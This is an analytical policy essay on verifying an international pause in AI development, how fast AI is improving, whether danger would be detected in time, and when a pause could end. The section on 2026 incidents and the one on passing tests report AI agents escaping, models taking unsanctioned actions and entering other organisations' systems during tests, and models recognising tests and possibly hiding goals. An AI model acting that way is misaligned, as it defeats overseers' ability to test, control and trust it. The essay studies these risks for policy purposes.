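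Another commenter thought the example of the king proved the opposite. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. If AI gained power as Parliament did, the process would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual handover.

A better reply to Davidson is that people may not want truthful advisers. Davidson tried to construct the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies gradually stop selling the honest kind. Some evidence supports the claim about customers. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI was distorting users' beliefs or making value judgements for them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but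 users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these signs. The study covered individual users, so it can't show that whole societies would make the same choice.

Retired people are some evidence for Davidson's view. They don't earn wages or serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies work hard to please them because they vote and own property. But they live among workers who expect to retire, and the state still needs those workers. If everyone were retired, nobody with economic power would have a personal reason to defend pensions. One reply to Davidson adds that losing a pension is more dangerous than losing savings while still working, because pensioners can't earn more and may starve.

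Davidson makes a strong objection to the idea that aligned AI would disempower everyone. The objection is much less reassuring for most people, because Davidson thinks it more likely that a few people would keep their influence and the rest would depend on them.

Davidson would also leave most of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. This makes sense if people keep the power to respond, but the experience of oil states suggests that they might not. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not.

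## Could a pause be verified, and how long would it hold?

A long pause in AI development would require countries to check on each other, because a rival could carry on in secret, whereas a country can reserve its judgeships for people without checking what anyone else is doing. Each government would want to know where its rival's AI chips are, what they are computing and what the rival's researchers are working on. Large groups of chips in one place are fairly easy to find. It is harder to tell what they are computing, and hardest to check research, which may need little more than a good idea and a few computers.

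### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends starting with compute, because large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Even outsiders can find the biggest sites. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports and satellite images, then estimates their power and computing capacity, partly from building permits and company disclosures.

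*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to keep track of the chips in data centres. Inspectors could count them and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Alternatively, the chips could report their location remotely.

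Under the AI 2040 plan, the United States and China would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. Governments would then trace existing chips and move them to monitored sites. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5% of these chips. Most are in giant data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC should lead to most of the others. The records would be least useful for smuggled chips, which a government planning to cheat would have good reason to buy.

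The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. In the AI 2040 scenario, the world would have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million. Running at half their maximum speed, they could do 10²⁶ operations, close to the size of today's largest training runs, in just over nine hours. They would probably have many different owners, though. The scenario's example of a covert project has about 500,000, which would need a little over two days for the same computation.

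The AI 2040 team nevertheless expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the legal companies would have about 200 times as much compute for research. But the team fears that a hidden project could take the lead during a halt.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Most proposals would let people keep using existing AI, so data centres would stay open. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of verification. Inference-only verification checks that chips are used only to run permitted models. Training verification checks that new training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Training verification is harder, but a slowdown needs it because development continues. AI 2040 would begin with inference-only verification and add training verification later. Lui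 warns against putting nearly all the effort into inference-only verification.

One method is to limit the connections between racks of chips. During training, racks normally exchange huge updates to the model, while a rack that answers users' questions sends mostly text. Inspectors could remove the fastest connections and cap the others at, say, 10 megabytes a second. An update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would then take about 28 hours to send. Some training methods need much less communication, but it is unclear how well they would work on the largest models.

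Inspectors could also record the traffic and rerun a random sample of tasks to check that an approved model produces the same answers. If they rerun one task in a thousand, a cheat who slips in *n* forbidden tasks escapes detection with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 tasks and less than 1% for 5,000. If the rules limit the size of each task, a useful training run would need far more than 5,000, so a small sample is enough. Privacy is the bigger problem. Inspectors who rerun tasks on their own computers might see users' conversations and the company's methods, but if the company supplies the computers, inspectors can't be sure what program is running.

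Some chips can already provide evidence of what they are and what code they run. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes platform attestation, which lets a third party confirm that a chip is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, can show what code is running in a sealed part of the chip. But to rely on this evidence, China would have to trust that an American chip designer had kept no way to forge it.

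Measuring electricity avoids that problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor outside an AI chip and recorded the current the chip drew for 23.4 hours. A program learned to recognize permitted work without any examples of forbidden training. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with permitted work, the program caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

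But the monitor depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the recording is made, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would have more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of monitors together.

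None of this is ready to use between rival states. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on MIRI's website, proposes a system that governments could add to existing data centres, and asks experts to point out errors. The AI 2040 team thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, is a little more cautious. It predicts that rules for data centres will become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

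Governments could verify a pause today, but David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they would probably have to shut down the data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better monitoring would let them turn the data centres back on.

### Checking what researchers are working on

Controlling large data centres would not stop people from finding better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft halt treaty requires registration only for clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so clusters that small would not have to be registered.

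Other facts make research easier to control. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If governments made the work illegal, most of them would probably stop, and investors would leave too. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

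The paper lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance, in four groups.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff | Inspectors must already know about the organisation |
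| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask models to do | Unregistered chips escape the checks |
| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Better security at AI companies, limits on releasing models that can do AI research | These slow a cheat down without revealing the cheating |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects. Governments could use both immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for paying whistleblowers. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also promise asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families.

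At known organisations, an AI system could read all the code and tell inspectors only whether the code broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. But someone would have to make sure that the organisation submitted the right code and that the reviewing AI was competent, hard to fool and not trying to sabotage the agreement. Human auditors are an older method, and the American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

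Checking large training runs for new methods seems particularly useful, because a group that made a discovery on a small hidden cluster could not use it on a large registered one without showing inspectors the code. To keep the discovery secret, the group could use it only on the chips it had hidden.

Secret data centres are therefore the hardest problem for Scher, and they become more dangerous as AI improves. At present a covert project needs experts as well as chips, and one of those experts might reveal it. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips, and there might be almost nobody left to report it.

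Inspection can also spread the knowledge it is supposed to control. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 wanted Chinese officials in American AI laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, with strict limits on publication. Another replied that if a laboratory discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret. The first agreed that this would still be very bad, though better than letting everyone have it.

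### Lessons from arms control

Disputes over inspection have held up arms control before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban came down to how many inspections each country would allow on its territory every year. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect. An AI agreement might similarly ban large training runs but allow small experiments.

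A right to inspect may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. START, a treaty between Washington and Moscow, more simply forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar monitoring.

In a 1989 American assessment of START, verification meant detecting a violation, judging whether it mattered, and judging whether officials could respond in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to ask the last of these questions about a pause in AI development.

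### How long would there be to respond?

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving AI for 36 months once it can automate machine-learning engineering, and to continue only safety research. At each review, either government can keep the agreement or secretly resume development.

The follower would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, twice as long as its lag suggests. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from adopting the leader's discoveries. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy and it has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and copying closes a share δ of the gap *G* each month. The follower then catches up after

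ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

If copying closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month and starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, the leader could pause alone for ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, before the follower overtook it.

During an agreed pause, both countries keep installing chips. Under the model's assumptions, their total computing power doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. The gap in AI ability stays the same, but the later a country starts to cheat, the more chips it has to do it with. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

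A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can fail. Suppose the deadline is 12 months. If the follower cheats after a year and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

### Where month 18.9 comes from

Gan gives each outcome a value to find out when cooperation would fail. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one cheats successfully. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

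| What happens to a country | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cheats, and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Cooperating is worth 2.5, which is more than cheating when *p* is above about 32%, so monitoring can deter a cheat even if it usually fails to catch one in time.

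Monitoring costs money, however, and a country will join only if cooperation is still worth more than racing after it has paid. The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring it takes to reach a 32% chance of detecting cheating. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they do so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Each country pays 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both limits can be met only if *w* is at least 6.89 months.

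| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth.

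### What would change the date?

Countries could make the agreement last longer by also promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check that they do. In the model's simulations of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, because the follower would otherwise do less safety research. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the table of values, lowering it to 6.8%. Cooperation then becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement holds until month 25.5.

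If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8, when the model stops applying. Only about four months of the pause would be left by then, so the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

Other changes are less encouraging.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
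| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute and copies nothing | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |

Monitoring costs and the growth of compute most affect when the agreement fails. Gan treats that growth as fixed, but governments could limit it. If neither country could add chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and this reason for the agreement to fail would disappear. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months, so governments would be working against a strong trend. The AI 2040 plan to destroy new data centres if the deal collapses has a similar purpose. But better training methods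 could shorten the catch-up time even without new chips, so limits on research would still matter.

### How much weight can these numbers bear?

Nobody has measured how much governments value control of AI or what a unit of monitoring would cost, so Gan chose illustrative numbers for both. The date is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

The risks in the table of values are also milder than those in the model's own simulations, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance. With those figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months, safety research has made a race less dangerous and the threat to restart becomes believable, but cooperation then holds only from month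 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version with a much safer race, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop almost immediately.

A 32% chance of detection may also be too low for a nervous government. It is enough to deter a country that behaves as modeled, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. To catch 90% of attempts at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what they gain from cooperating.

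The model also assumes that every reported violation is real, although Kimpson's experiment produced a false alarm in less than nine hours. It counts the resources used for monitoring but not the risk that inspections might reveal secrets a military badly wants to protect. These omissions probably make the example too optimistic.

Another assumption may instead overstate the risk of waiting while a rival cheats. The model treats a country that pauses as having lost its position once its rival passes the point where that country stopped. But even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Being overtaken matters only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's weapons. Governments might also renew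 the agreement repeatedly, which could make cheating less attractive, but the model doesn't cover this.

The argument about compute is more reliable than the dates, and it is a problem for AI 2040. Its proposed pause would last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips or some other guarantee.

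### Which kinds of pause could governments check?

| Kind of pause | Could governments check it now? | How long might it last? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One country pauses alone | It needs no foreign inspections | 6 to 12 months, until a rival catches up |
| Countries shut down their large AI data centres | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | Probably months, because people would lose the AI services they use |
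| Training stops but existing models keep running | Not reliably, and the equipment is one to a few years away | Roughly one to three years if chips keep accumulating, and perhaps longer if governments limit them |
| Training continues below an agreed ceiling | No, and it is harder to check than a stop to training | AI 2040 wants about ten years, which would depend on controlling the growth of compute |
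| A halt for decades that also covers research | Only partly, because nobody can reliably find every small cluster | Until a small hidden cluster is enough to train a dangerous model |

The durations are rough judgements, and politics could end any of these pauses sooner, as it did the nuclear deal with Iran.

A government that wanted a pause soon could shut down data centres and reopen them as monitoring equipment became available. If engineers had already tested the equipment, the shutdown would be shorter and a rival would be more easily persuaded to accept it. So building the equipment now would be worthwhile even for a government that has not decided whether to pause.

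## Would danger be seen in time, and would extra time help?

A government that could verify a pause would still have to decide when to start one and what must happen before it ends. Ordinary regulation lets companies keep building, on the assumption that people will notice a dangerous model while they can still act. Events in 2026 gave reason to doubt this. A pause assumes that researchers will do something useful with the extra time, and experts disagree about whether they would.

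### How fast is AI improving?

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before post-training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A model that typically gave the right token a 50% chance would give it 51% after a year at the old rate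 and 58% after a year at the new one.

The change in overall progress is probably smaller than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. The old rate therefore greatly understates progress in those years. OpenAI also used only a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

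The fall in loss may also be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. Broader indexes of AI ability show no similar break, and METR suggested in a note of 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

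### How much research does AI do?

If AI is speeding up its own development, progress could keep accelerating. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models did the rating and people supervised the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

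Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited its latest gains to more compute and investment. A month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, so the company's evidence against a speed-up is less clear than it seemed.

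The three companies measured different things. AI could do a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster, because the part AI can't do often holds projects up. METR (2026) warned in July that code output is also hard to translate into research productivity.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

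labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI doubles a company's effective research labour and nothing else changes, its research goes about 46% faster. If the company also doubles its research compute, its research goes twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that limit research compute. Such a limit would reduce the benefit from AI researchers without anyone having to police how they are used.

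A separate dispute is whether the acceleration is compounding. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous author, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, when they adopted large-scale training in reasoning (OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in late 2025). Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no change. Two separate jumps would be less alarming than a feedback loop, but would still leave both companies moving about twice as fast as before.

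### Laws take longer

Even the fastest recent AI laws came into force about a year after they were introduced. The last column of the table shows how many years each period's progress would have taken at OpenAI's old rate, assuming loss kept falling at the new rate.

| Rules | Introduced | In force | Time taken | Equivalent at the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 7 years |
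| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 13 years |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | 30 years |

The new rate may not last, and loss exaggerates the change in overall progress. But even if AI were improving only twice as fast as before, a law that took 22 months would arrive after almost four years' worth of progress at the old pace.

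The European case also shows that a law can start with the wrong target. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models because ChatGPT's release was still 19 months away. Legislators had to add those rules during the negotiations.

Lawmakers can shorten the delay by letting an agency update the technical rules, but the agency would still need a reliable measure of danger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An agency able to act within a week might still recognize the danger too late.

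### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best public test of whether a company would notice danger is probably METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR had not yet embedded evaluators at the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

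Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, that their known faults would do little damage, and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If it had, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

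METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

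This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors. A model that is safe because it can't do much damage becomes less safe as it improves, whereas good alignment or strong safeguards might keep it safe for longer. A regulator who read only the conclusion that risk was low could easily miss the difference.

METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May. It agreed that an earlier Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

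METR had more access in November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if outside experts can conclude only months later that a model may have passed it.

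Other warnings have come late. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, states that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a safety filter related to chemical and biological weapons.

### What the incidents of 2026 imply

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident implies that governments need fast, compulsory reporting from inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents began escaping in May, but the company told the public only in late July, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary. The UK AI Security Institute incident implies that safety rules must also cover testing, even when a government runs the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions that affected real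 people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs.

Companies can also overlook incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The search found three, which Anthropic disclosed in July, but it had missed a batch of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

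The wider scan shows that companies can search their records on a very large scale once they know what to look for. But a seven-month delay would be far too long if a model were capable of serious harm. Legislators also need time. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

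Employees may see danger before officials do. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

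Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would protect customers but, as Anthropic told Axios, it does not make a model safe. It would also leave regulators with less to observe, since most outside researchers can study only public models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

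Axios relied on insiders, and it is hard to know how representative they are. But their fears are a kind of warning that test scores don't provide, and they strengthen the case for protecting staff who report a danger.

### How a dangerous model could pass its tests

Some failures go unnoticed because nobody looks in the right place. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned model might also hide its goals. Testers would then see the same good behaviour from it as from a safe model.

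Models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. In a November study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less in a replayed test but more often said they were being tested. They may therefore have attacked less partly because they recognized the test.

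Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Training can make this problem worse, since good scores on alignment tests may, according to Cotra, only show that models have learned to game them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and that every aligned model passes every test. If a fraction *m* of misaligned models passes each test, independently of the others, then after *n* passes the chance that the model is misaligned is

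0.2*m*ⁿ / (0.2*m*ⁿ + 0.8).

The table compares a test that catches 70% of misaligned models with one that catches only 5%, because most of them recognise it.

| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment if each test catches 70% | Chance of misalignment if each test catches 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 16% |

Five tests would almost settle whether a model is dangerous if the tests were good, but would hardly change anyone's mind if they were bad. Bad tests could be even less informative in practice, because a model that recognises one artificial environment can probably recognise others like it, so more testing would add almost no information.

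This weakens any rule that allows a government to act only when a test shows danger. Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer would have no reliable proof either. Tests are still worth requiring because they can catch open misbehaviour and careless mistakes, which made up most of the incidents of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about a capable model with an incentive to hide misbehaviour.

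### What could people do with the time?

Amodei and Kokotajlo both want a slowdown but disagree about how much the extra time would help. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are a "gold mine of insight" into how alignment fails. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research themselves.

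Amodei and Kokotajlo are partly talking about different goals. Amodei wants to make the next few generations of models safer, and better monitoring and cleaner training might achieve a lot of that in two years. Kokotajlo wants to know how to align a mind smarter than its makers, and companies could meet Amodei's goal while still being far from this one. Kokotajlo thinks developers may have to spend extra time on alignment at each stage, which he compares to the way seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

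Their estimates also depend on how much AI can help. Suppose human researchers would need 15 years to solve alignment, and AI tools let them work three times as fast. They would then need five years, and two years would get them 40% of the way. Kokotajlo's hope of success within a few years depends on much greater help, from AIs that do research and are themselves aligned. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time, although they probably could if governments carried out Plan A really well.

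Researchers also have to make some progress on alignment before they can trust AI to help with it. They can partly get around this by giving AI tasks whose results people can check, such as finding bugs in monitoring software, but AI's help is most doubtful on the questions that people understand least.

Amodei and Bostrom both think that alignment researchers need capable models to study, which counts against pausing too early. But if researchers still have a lot to learn from today's models, they could study them for some time without building stronger ones.

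It is harder to tell whether these models have the faults that will matter later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If the worst problems appear only in stronger models, researchers would spend part of a long pause at today's level on the wrong problems. A pause would be most useful just below the level at which a model could escape control, but Cotra argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead. A mistimed pause would waste time if it came somewhat too early and could be fatal if it came too late.

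Some useful work doesn't depend on a breakthrough. Companies could publish how their alignment training and monitoring work in enough detail for competitors to copy them. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, which usually leave out the details they need. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from going faster, could also judge the evidence for themselves. A company could start on this immediately, but has little reason to assign its best people to it during a race.

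### When could a pause end?

Pachocki has suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is more useful than a fixed date because companies could continue only after making progress on safety.

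A limit based only on loss would miss some gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not measure reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Companies that hit the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods.

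In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among models anyone can download, those with the same loss improved 52% as fast as the best ones did overall. If frontier models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would gain about 5.8 months for every year it lasted. To gain the one or two years Amodei wants, the cap would have to last about two or four years.

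A pause also needs milestones for safety, and these are harder to choose than the limit. Lifland would look for researchers who can predict a more capable model's behaviour before they train it. The evidence from 2026 suggests some others:

- Auditors find faults that another team has deliberately trained into a model, including a model trained to hide them.
- Models can no longer reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary work.
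- Monitoring catches dangerous behaviour within minutes, and later searches of the records find nothing that it missed.
- Outside evaluators judge the risk to be low because of alignment and safeguards, even if they assume that the model is capable of serious harm.

Regulators could measure how well auditors find faults by planting some in models. If auditors found all 30 planted faults, they could be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 10% of similar ones. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to find about 300 in a row. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so even 300 successes would not prove a model safe, but they would be much better evidence than a model's good behaviour in tests it recognises as tests.

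The last condition is the most demanding, and according to METR, Anthropic did not meet it in July. Deciding whether a company has met it takes judgement rather than measurement, so evaluators would have to publish enough evidence for other experts to challenge them. A cautious government might allow only a small increase in capability each time companies met the conditions, then require them to meet the conditions again with the stronger model.

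Companies may abandon conditions they set for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic was criticized for removing from its safety policy a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable while the science is immature, but a company under commercial pressure could use it to resume whenever waiting became expensive. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on the conditions before a pause began and requiring a public explanation for any later change.

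## Would people still be needed under a pause or under regulation?

Researchers could meet every safety condition for ending a pause while most people lost their jobs. Even with a decade's delay, only 8% of Americans in the AI 2040 scenario have jobs by 2036–37, compared with about 60% of adults today.

### Why the jobs go

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares expert-level AI to an extra population that works faster and more cheaply than people. The human population grows by a percent or two a year, while the AI population could double once or twice a year as factories produce more chips and robots. AI takes over desk jobs first, then physical work once there are enough robots.

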